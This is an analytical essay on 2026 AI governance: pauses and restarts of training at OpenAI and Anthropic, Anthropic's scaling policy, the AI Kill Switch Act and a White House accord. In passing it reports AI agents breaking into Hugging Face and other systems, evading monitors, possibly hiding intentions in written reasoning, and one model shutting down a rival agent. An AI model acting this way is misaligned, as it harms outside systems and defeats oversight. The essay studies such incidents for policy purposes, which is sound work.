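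A board should not have to approve an emergency pause, because waiting for directors would waste critical hours. Requiring its approval for a restart is more reasonable, because nobody loses control of a model while it is switched off, and directors would have time to read and question the evidence. OpenAI promised in August to write clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which implies that its staff lacked clear rules in June and July. After the fight over Altman's removal in 2023, directors might also find it easier to refuse a restart than to order a halt, since the engineers would already have stopped the run.

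OpenAI had made at least one other stop before these, when it suspended internal access to a model trained for long tasks after limited use revealed failures that its tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described the suspension the day before the company disclosed the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI has since stated a general commitment to slow or stop any system it cannot sufficiently safeguard. This commitment is useful, but outsiders cannot hold anyone to it without knowing who is responsible for keeping it.

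### A stop needs someone to see the danger

These powers are useful only if someone receives a warning. Suppose a company monitors half of its training runs, and dangerous behaviour is equally likely in all of them. Even if its staff respond perfectly to every alert, they will miss about half of the dangerous runs until the damage appears somewhere else. Giving more people the authority to order a halt would not help staff detect those runs sooner.

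OpenAI was in roughly this position in July. Its monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, did not cover the ExploitGym tests. OpenAI says its newer system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI tested the system on an incident it had already studied, and it had used hindsight to improve the monitors for its investigation, so the next incident may be harder to catch. Responders on 27 June also had about two weeks before the break-in, and they let the run continue.

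METR and Redwood Research tested the system that OpenAI was using on 21 July to monitor its internal agents. For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which METR published in October 2026, two researchers spent three weeks with deep access to the system and found several ways for an agent to avoid it. One exploit could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The researchers also found that nobody was monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the test began.

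This last finding seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement in August that it had monitored many of its frontier reinforcement learning runs before the incident, though the two may refer to different systems. OpenAI's own accounts also differ. In one August document it described its earlier monitoring as focused partly on those runs, and in another as focused on coding agents rather than research. OpenAI told the researchers that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

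Another weakness of monitoring a model's written reasoning is that the reasoning does not always accurately describe what the model is doing. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged this risk and said the company had designed its training to minimise the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions in their written reasoning. If that fails, staff could receive fewer alerts just as the models become more dangerous, and might wrongly conclude that the models are safe.

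### Common limits

Each halt delayed OpenAI while its competitors could keep working. In February, Anthropic had given up a commitment to pause training, citing the problem of one developer stopping alone. Altman called for industry-wide safety standards in August, but said OpenAI would act alone in the meantime. In September, he and Amodei joined other industry leaders in asking for a slower pace, and OpenAI wrote that the industry could not "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Pachocki proposed common limits in November.

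Limits that bound every frontier developer would remove most of the competitive disadvantage of stopping, but it is hard to choose what should trigger them. If incidents trigger them, the companies with the best monitoring will have to stop most often because they will find the most incidents, and companies that look less carefully will gain an advantage. A trigger based on tests of a model's abilities avoids this problem but depends on who runs the tests, and OpenAI ran its own before deciding that Astra might be Critical. With either trigger, someone outside the company would need the right to see and verify its logs.

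Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state judge to prevent OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. He invited Altman to join the request if he "meant what he said about slowing down".

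## Anthropic's withheld model and delayed training, 2026

OpenAI halted training after its agents had got onto the internet without permission. Anthropic had more time to think when it held back three times in 2026. In February it reversed three days of training on a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. In April it released that model only to selected organisations. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January at the earliest. Nobody outside the company had set a deadline for any of these decisions, so its rules and officers had a fair chance to work as intended.

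### Who decides

Anthropic's safety framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which had gone through eight versions by the end of May 2026. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes sure the company carries out the policy. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took that post in 2024, according to AI Productivity. He and Amodei decide whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability and whether its safeguards are good enough. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

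In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) says the February 2026 version of the policy gives the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust veto points on big capability advances. He doesn't put much weight on them because Anthropic can rewrite the policy at any time. He calls it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

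The Trust's main power, which lies outside the policy, is to elect and remove the directors who hold a majority of the board's authorised seats. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the Trust cannot dismiss Amodei, the chief executive, or order anyone to stop a training run. To stop a run against his wishes, the trustees would have to persuade or replace directors, who would then have to instruct or dismiss him.

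Since 29 April 2026, the policy has also required Anthropic to brief the Trust regularly. The Trust can ask for an outside review of the company's Risk Reports, which set out how dangerous Anthropic thinks its models are, and it must approve the reviewers. OpenAI's directors had to rely on one executive's screenshots in 2023, so the right to call in outsiders is useful. However, it does little to help the Trust act quickly, because a review takes weeks.

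### From a duty to pause to a freedom to pause

In the first version of the policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to adopt stricter safeguards if a model passed a set level of dangerous ability, and to pause training of more powerful models if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Later versions loosened this commitment in steps.

| Version | In force from | What it asked of Anthropic |
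|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pause training if abilities outgrow the required safeguards |
| 2.0 to 2.2 | October 2024 | If stricter safeguards are not ready, reduce the interim risk "to acceptable levels" |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Publish safety goals and grade progress towards them |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Nothing new, but a statement that the company may pause |

The second version still had some force. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 required the company to act "promptly" if it could not introduce the stricter safeguards at once, and a pause in training was among the measures available. But by then Anthropic had also dropped a 2023 promise to define the fourth of its safety levels before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under third-level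 safeguards without publishing the fourth level in the promised detail. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the company had changed how the levels worked in October 2024.

Version 3.0 replaced the remaining if-then promises with goals. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not confidently call them safe, but the results did not prove they were dangerous. Laboratory trials took so long that better models were out before the trials finished. Second, the federal government had lost interest in safety rules. Third, one company could not build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report's judgment that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

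The last reason is also an argument for keeping the old rule. If nobody can protect a model of a certain power, a promise not to train it without protection requires the company to stop, as the promise was meant to do. Anthropic replies that it would then have stopped alone while less careful developers went on. That may be true, and the company at least changed the rule openly instead of defining the higher levels so loosely that it could always comply. But it changed the rule shortly before the rule was likely to become a burden. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February, the same day that Anthropic gave its own staff access to the first early version of Mythos Preview. The timing doesn't prove that the model prompted the change, since a rewrite of this size takes months.

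The current wording on pausing dates from version 3.1. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) says that it remains "free to take measures such as pausing the development of our AI systems" whenever it considers that appropriate, even where the policy does not require it, and that this was already true under version 3.0. The sentence gives Anthropic no new power, since any company is free to stop its own work, and does not oblige it to pause. Version 3.3, from May, redefined a threshold for biological and chemical weapons and made smaller changes to the reporting rules and terminology.

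### Mythos Preview in February and April

The February reversal is the least documented of the three decisions. Reversing three days of training means returning to an earlier saved copy of the model and losing what it learned afterwards. A step this small does not need board approval. Amodei or Kaplan could have overruled it that day, and directors would probably have heard of it only later, if at all.

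In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to the organisations in Project Glasswing, for use in cyber defence, because of the model's hacking abilities. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi compared this to OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 in 2019, and thought Anthropic had the better case because Mythos Preview had already found numerous bugs, while GPT-2's danger was speculative. According to gu-log (2026), a blog that summarised the model's 244-page system card, Anthropic's policy did not require the restriction.

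Amodei has since used the episode as his main example of restraint. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports his statement that the company held Mythos back for four months, from February to June. He believes Anthropic probably lost much of its lead of several months over competitors as a result. If so, the company gave up more by restricting Mythos than through either of the other two decisions, and it did so just after its policy had stopped requiring such restrictions. This is good evidence that its leaders will sometimes give up revenue when no rule forces them to.

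Despite the restriction, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical essay by a software developer. Separately, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, and that route stayed open for several weeks (The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip. The April decision did not affect Anthropic's own staff, who had been using the model since February.

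### The training run that did not start

By late October Anthropic had decided to postpone pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. The run had not begun, though some headlines called the delay a halt. Amodei said the delay would last at least six weeks and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with safety progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). He called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

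Amodei acknowledged in the notes to his essay that smaller-scale research continued and would make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Sales and releases also continued. Anthropic had released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

Anthropic used the delay to move dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety, security, monitoring and compliance, with more than 100 others to follow. Together they made up roughly 3% of the company's staff, which numbered about 5,300 at the end of September, but a larger share of the people who build models. Anthropic also moved sensitive training onto isolated computers to make the weights harder to steal, and dealt with more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems.

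Amodei also added a cooling-off rule. For 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Safety and security work is exempt. The rule aims to slow the loop in which each model helps to build a better one. If Anthropic trained such a model every three months, its newest model would be unavailable for this research about 15% of the time. The real slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

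He also stressed that the delay was proactive and that neither a security incident nor a credible fear of one had prompted it. This is plausible, but Anthropic had disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic published a month later, attributed this to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models, one of them a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. After such incidents, Anthropic suspended some hacking tests and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning. The November delay was meant to improve the same two things, security and alignment. Even if no single incident triggered it, the summer's incidents must have made it easier to argue for inside the company.

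The announcement was also late, because Anthropic had already disclosed the delay on 26 October, among the risks to investors in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. There it gave the theft of weights and intellectual property as the reason, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. It added alignment in the essay five weeks later. Perhaps the purpose of the delay had grown, or perhaps the lawyers who wrote the prospectus cared mainly about theft. The reason affects how much credit the company deserves, because a delay to protect its most valuable property would be ordinary prudence for any business.

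### Who could have overruled Amodei?

The board had weeks to consider both the April restriction and the November delay, and it could have instructed Amodei to release Mythos Preview widely, start training on schedule, or wait longer. News reports of the November delay mention neither a board vote nor any view from the Trust. In April the Trust did not yet have its formal right to regular briefings.

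The listing on 19 November raised $81 billion and brought in thousands of new owners, but gave them almost no say. Anthropic sold the public Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Its seven founders, including Amodei, jointly hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors not chosen by the Trust. Google and Amazon hold shares without ordinary votes. Public shareholders will have "zero voice", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). A fund therefore could not vote the directors out, whether it wanted faster releases or more caution.

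The Trust is also weaker than its majority of seats suggests. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule it. They have a formal procedure for doing so, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave in 2023 to defeat their board. Anthropic's employees vote through a special class of share, on limited matters and almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. This does, however, give more weight to employees who may care more than most about the mission.

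The listing did not change the directors' legal duty. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and its stated mission of developing AI responsibly. This duty allows them to accept a loss for the sake of safety but does not require it. The prospectus warned investors that they might do so.

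The listing made it easier to sue the directors. Shareholders can sue over the balancing duty only if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. A funding round before the listing valued Anthropic at $965 billion, so 2% would have been worth about $19 billion. At the 30 November share price, about 19,000 shares are now enough. Such a case would still be hard to win, because Delaware courts defer to directors who are informed and have no conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgement could have made their decision. The same deference protects a decision to continue training. People outside the company cannot sue under this provision, even if a dangerous model might harm them.

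Tech Trenches, which is hostile to Anthropic, accepts that the company did postpone something, because a false statement to investors in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk gives outsiders some assurance that the delay happened, but not that it was long enough.

Money may influence future decisions more than the law does. Anthropic has agreed to about $450 billion of cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, most of which it cannot cancel. Spread evenly, that is $5 billion to $7 billion every six weeks. The November delay wasted little of this, since the company could use the machines for customers and for smaller research. Halting everything would be far more expensive. thezvi also reads the prospectus as presenting AI that speeds up AI research as essential to keeping up with competitors, and the 14-day rule holds back that kind of AI.

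### How good are the assessments?

Amodei wrote in the November essay that he believes Anthropic can build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei explains neither why he believes this nor how he would find out he was wrong. How he would find out depends largely on the company's Risk Reports, the main record of what its leaders know about the danger.

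Anthropic first rated the risk from misalignment as very low, then raised it to low in August 2026, partly because of how Mythos 5 behaved in tests designed to provoke it. In one test, several agents competed for resources in a shared workspace, and Mythos 5 shut down a competing agent (ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*). Anthropic also later raised a rating in its February report from very low to low, because the report had overlooked the platforms on which contractors rate its models' answers. METR, the evaluation group that investigated the Hugging Face attack, had separately reviewed the February report's section on automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that a staff survey it relied on provided little evidence either way.

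On 20 October METR published its review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to the company's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* says the review questioned the method but affirmed the result.

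How much a reassuring report should ease a chief executive's concern depends on how likely it was to come out differently if the danger were real. To use invented numbers, suppose he starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the risk is high. If the assessment gives a low rating 90% of the time when the risk is low, but also 60% of the time when it is high, a low rating reduces that chance only to about 7%. If the assessment missed a high risk just 10% of the time, a low rating would reduce it to about 1%. METR's doubt about detection is about how often an assessment would miss a high risk, which is the 60% in this example.

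METR's reason for agreeing is more worrying for the decision due in January, because a rating that depends on the models' limits does not carry over to a more capable model, and those limits are receding quickly. METR reported in November that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from that report that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The policy leaves it to Kaplan and Amodei to judge whether the company has crossed that threshold.

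### Restraint on the company's own terms

Anthropic's defenders can point out that the company gave up months of sales of its best model in the spring and at least six weeks of its lead in the autumn. It remained financially healthy and had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before its listing. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei published his essay, which shows that a delay need not frighten investors, but not that they welcomed it, because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

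Amodei argues more broadly that good practice spreads, in what he calls a race to the top. The early record gives this some support. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. When Amodei first asked the industry to slow down, in an essay of 12 September, Sam Altman publicly agreed almost at once. Within hours of the November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed their own limits on how far AI should surpass people. But competitors that copied Anthropic's promises in 2023 may also copy its retreat from them.

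Critics answer that a company free to choose when to hold back will choose a convenient time. Ten days after the September essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. It explained that it wanted a slower pace for models that could fully automate AI research, which did not yet exist (Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*). The distinction is coherent, but it exempted every model Anthropic was selling. In June, when officials wanted Fable 5 withdrawn, the company kept it running until it was ordered to withdraw it. The pattern fits a company that will accept costs to avoid a danger it is convinced of, but resists acting on someone else's judgment of danger.

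Anthropic might also gain from the laws Amodei wants. They would require testing, resident inspectors and waiting periods for every developer at or near the frontier, and a company with Anthropic's money can meet these requirements more easily than a smaller one trying to catch up. A draft bill that the company had circulated in Congress leaked in October. According to Tech Trenches, it would have let the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and it would have overridden some state rules. The company promised to revise the language on state law, and in his November essay Amodei asks for federal rules that states can exceed. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge that Anthropic is capturing its regulators, because capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, whereas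 the argument about AI is public, but the draft bill became public through a leak.

A delay that makes the training run safer is useful even if the motive is self-interest. The more practical problem is that Anthropic set the original start date, defines what counts as enough progress, and will decide when to begin. Nobody outside the company can check the 14-day rule either, because Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work and what counts as capabilities work. Amodei himself wrote that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

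His partial remedy is to have outside evaluators work inside the company with the access of an employee, as bank examiners do. Anthropic has promised this, and METR's researchers spent eleven weeks there between August and October. They saw a great deal, but Anthropic then redacted much of the evidence they had found most informative. thezvi thinks developers, including Anthropic, are not giving evaluators full employee-like access because they have trade secrets to protect. An evaluator with that access could find out in January whether the security work was finished before training began, but could not stop the run under the present policy.

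## The AI Kill Switch Act and the White House accord

OpenAI and Anthropic held back in 2026 under rules they had written and could rewrite. Politicians in Washington offered two ways to make such decisions less of a private matter. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July. The White House accord of 29 September leaves the power with the companies and calls for a board committee at each to oversee safety. Congress has not passed the bill, and nobody can enforce the accord.

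### Which companies and models the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers models developed with computing that would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. It covers a company if it runs such a model, offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer their models only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The Act would almost certainly cover OpenAI and Anthropic because of their existing products.

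The thresholds leave some gaps. A laboratory that trained the most capable model in the world but sold nothing would be outside the bill, and so would a new company until the January after its first year of large sales. Because the $100 million threshold is based on the price of computing rather than the amount, models of a given size would fall outside the bill as cloud computing got cheaper. It is also unclear whether failed experiments count towards the total. The secretary could fix most of this, because the bill requires the secretary to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. But this power does not cover the definition of an incident, which matters more.

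### What counts as an incident

The secretary could give an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of four events would count:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the model down.
- The model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and as a result at least 10 people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
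- The model conceals an ability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Three of the events require no harm, although summaries such as PolicyRisk's emphasise the ones involving deaths and damage. For example, if a programming agent at a customer's office deleted a file it had been told to keep and hid the deletion from a monitoring tool, the secretary could, on a literal reading, issue an order. An order to shut down the whole model over one file would probably be overturned if challenged.

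None of these events counts if it happens during red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, or during "other structured testing". Without this exception, a company would have to report every test that provoked bad behaviour, and might run fewer tests.

### From the order to the appeal

A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. The secretary would then decide, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department that helps defend civilian networks. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence but would not need their agreement. One person would still sign, as Howard Lutnick did when he restricted Anthropic's models in June, but Lutnick had no duty to consult anyone. A second or third department might catch a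 mistake if it examined the evidence itself instead of just reading CISA's assessment.

The order would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. It could require the company to suspend one account or one pattern of use, cut off all users, stop the model from producing answers, or shut it down. When writing rules on what companies must be able to do, the secretary would also have to consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, and milder steps such as slowing a model, disabling a single ability or moving customers to an earlier version.

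The company would carry out the order, warn users as far as practicable, preserve the weights and logs, and confirm that it had finished. CISA would then have to verify this through an audit, an inspection or the company's data. That check looks sensible after OpenAI took nine days in July to find every copy of one family of models. The secretary would also have to report to Congress on the incident and the order, but the bill sets no deadline.

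A company that objected to an order would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and would have to obey in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to answer. No answer would count as a refusal, so the company might never receive a reason. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. The bill doesn't prevent that court from suspending an order, but in April the court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic.

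An order would have no expiry date, and the bill does not specify what a company must do to have it lifted. The FAA told airlines what to correct before a grounded 737 MAX could fly again, and Congress could easily add a similar requirement to the bill.

A company could face fines of up to $2 million a day for breaking the bill's rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, in both cases after a hearing. A company with annual sales of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, so it might find paying the fine cheaper than obeying. The bill has no criminal penalties, unlike the export law that Lutnick used. The attorney general could ask a federal court to intervene, which would probably worry a large company more than the fine.

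### Two cases from the summer of 2026

Lieu and Moran presented the bill as a response to two recent incidents. In one, a jailbreak led Lutnick to restrict Fable 5, a released model. In the other, OpenAI's agents, most of them running on an unreleased model, attacked Hugging Face during a test. Rep. Ted Lieu's office says in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents", but as written it may not cover either one.

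| | Fable 5 in June | OpenAI's agents in July |
|---|---|---|
| Is the company covered? | Almost certainly | Almost certainly |
| Is the model covered? | Yes, if developing it cost enough | Yes, if developing it cost enough |
| Was there a covered incident? | Probably not | Open to dispute |
| Who would sign an order? | Homeland Security secretary | Homeland Security secretary |
| Best ground for a challenge | Nothing had happened yet | It happened during a test |

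Amazon's researchers found the Fable jailbreak through what was arguably red-teaming. Even if it was not, the model had done what its users asked, without hiding anything or pursuing a goal of its own, and nobody reported deaths or damage. If a Chinese-linked group had used the jailbreak to cause $100 million of damage, the secretary could have acted, because Anthropic did not intend its model to do that. Some officials suspected that such a group had used it, but they never publicly alleged damage on that scale.

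Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the bill, described it as letting the government act when a released system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". But the bill uses the words "credible risk" only in the part about the abilities companies must maintain. It allows emergency orders only after an incident has occurred.

That requirement would have prevented what looks, on the public evidence, like a false alarm in June. It would be much less welcome if officials learned that a released model could help someone make a pathogen and had to wait for an attempt before acting. They probably would not wait. The bill leaves export law unchanged, so the commerce secretary could send another letter like the one in June, with fewer conditions attached.

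The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify. Broadband Breakfast notes that it began in an internal test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, and reads the bill as covering only systems that companies offer to others. That reading is doubtful, because the bill defines a covered model by its computing cost alone. The condition about offering a model to others is part of the definition of a covered company. OpenAI would meet that definition through the models behind ChatGPT, so an order could arguably reach any of its models that were expensive enough, released or not.

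The exception for testing is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI could argue that everything its agents did was part of the test, since it had told them to find and exploit flaws. The department could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place "in a controlled environment", which Hugging Face's servers were not. The department has the better argument, because otherwise even the worst accidents would be exempt if they happened during a test. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a secretary who had to act that night could not be sure of winning.

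OpenAI's second defence would be that the agents' goal was to solve the tasks it had given them, and only their methods were unauthorised. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute makes roughly this point in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), describing "a system that was directed to do something, and then did it". The defence is weak where agents get around a monitoring system, because the bill lists subverting a monitor as an example of lost control.

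OpenAI's much smaller incident of 20 September might fit the bill's terms better, because it happened in a training run rather than a test. It is less certain that the secretary could order the training itself to stop. The actions the bill names concern running a model and giving people access to it, although the secretary may order other proportionate steps.

The dates help explain the poor fit. The posted draft is from 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and eight days before OpenAI admitted its part, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026). The timing also weakens Reason's complaint that the bill may be a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident". Lieu and Moran added the incident to their case for the bill but do not seem to have adjusted the definitions to cover it, though a sentence or two would be enough.

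### What the companies signed

President Trump and six executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence after a meeting on 29 September. Four of the executives run companies that build frontier models: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Elon Musk (xAI), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) and Sundar Pichai (Google). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company, and Jensen Huang signed for the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon both supply frontier developers with computing power.

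The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the terms. Each company promises four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that it does not hack other systems "in unintended ways".
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
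- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The most useful part is that the auditors report directly to the committee. An auditor's report would have given the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman firmer evidence than one executive's screenshots. But none of the four layers expressly lets the committee stop anything. Directors could argue that they cannot ensure a repair unless they can halt the model until it is fixed, and a chief executive could answer that the power to oversee does not include the power to give orders.

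The accord applies more clearly to the Hugging Face attack than the bill does, because it has no exception for tests and unauthorised hacking is one of the few dangers it names. It would have changed less in the Fable dispute. Anthropic's board committee might have asked an outside evaluator whether the jailbreak was serious, which would have been an improvement on that afternoon's phone calls. But officials who disagreed with the answer would still have needed some other power to get the model withdrawn.

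Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It also names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). The Federal Trade Commission might have a case against a company that falsely and publicly claimed to have the accord's controls, since deceiving customers is already illegal, but a company that only had weak controls would face little legal risk.

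The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), this could expose them to claims under antitrust law, which restricts agreements among competitors, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. A shared rule on when to stop is therefore legally riskier than a separate rule at each company, although it would do more to remove the disadvantage of stopping alone.

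### Who can stop a model at Google, Meta and xAI

The accord matters most at companies that have said little about who can stop their models. OpenAI's framework gives the final decision to the chief executive or a delegate, and Anthropic's gives it to Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The frameworks that Google, Meta and xAI published in 2025 were less specific about who makes that decision.

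The February 2025 edition of Google's Frontier Safety Framework left "appropriate corporate governance bodies", such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, to approve the response to a dangerous ability. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, called for development to stop if a model posed a critical risk, and had a leadership team decide on releases. In August 2025 xAI wrote in its Risk Management Framework that it would temporarily shut down a system if leaving it running made a catastrophe materially more likely. This was the plainest promise of the three to switch off a running system, but it said only that "we" would do so. None of the documents named one officer with final authority to order a halt.

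A council that weighs evidence well can still be hard to assemble in the middle of the night. An engineer at any of the three companies who saw a model escape would presumably call a manager, but an outsider couldn't tell from those frameworks how many more calls it would take to reach someone who could order a shutdown.

An independent committee could help, but its members would need protection from removal, which the accord does not provide. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so he could soon remove directors who ordered a halt against his wishes.

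### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. His three deputies are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memo calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force has no statutory authority. It therefore cannot order a company to do anything, but its members can still use the powers of their own offices.

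The Force has 120 days to write a report, so it is due around the start of February. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a charter under which the Force will examine whether AI companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. Such a duty might be more useful than another power to order a halt, because officials can't halt something they don't know about. OpenAI took 84 days to tell an Australian agency about one breach.

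Lori Trahan, a House Democrat who works on AI bills, criticised the Force for lacking a lasting strategy backed by congressional authority. The criticism is fair and also applies to the accord, because the next president could ignore both.

### Objections to a kill switch

Thierer thinks the government is "far more likely" to use the bill "in the wrong ways" than to stop an emergency with it. His fear has a precedent in the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, which a judge found to be retaliation for the company's speech. The president can replace a Homeland Security secretary who refuses to sign an order, and the bill defines loss of control loosely enough that he could apply it to a company he dislikes.

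Lieu responds that the government needs "clear authority and process". He has a point, since officials already have a power they can misuse. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarizes Alan Rozenshtein's complaint about the June order, which was that the country had enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent standard for using it. The bill supplies a standard, a report to Congress and a route to court. But as long as it leaves the export power in place, an official acting in bad faith can use whichever law is less restrictive. The bill would protect companies better if it made its own procedure the only way to take a model offline in an emergency.

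An attacker who stole access to a shutdown mechanism, or forged an official order, might also switch off a model that hospitals and power companies depend on. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* argues that such a mechanism would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. Lieu and Moran did not address this danger when they announced the bill, but the bill's text limits it somewhat. The government would send an order to the company rather than hold a switch itself, so the company's staff could check that the order was genuine. The rules might require a backup for operations that rely on the model. The company's own controls would still be a target, as they are now.

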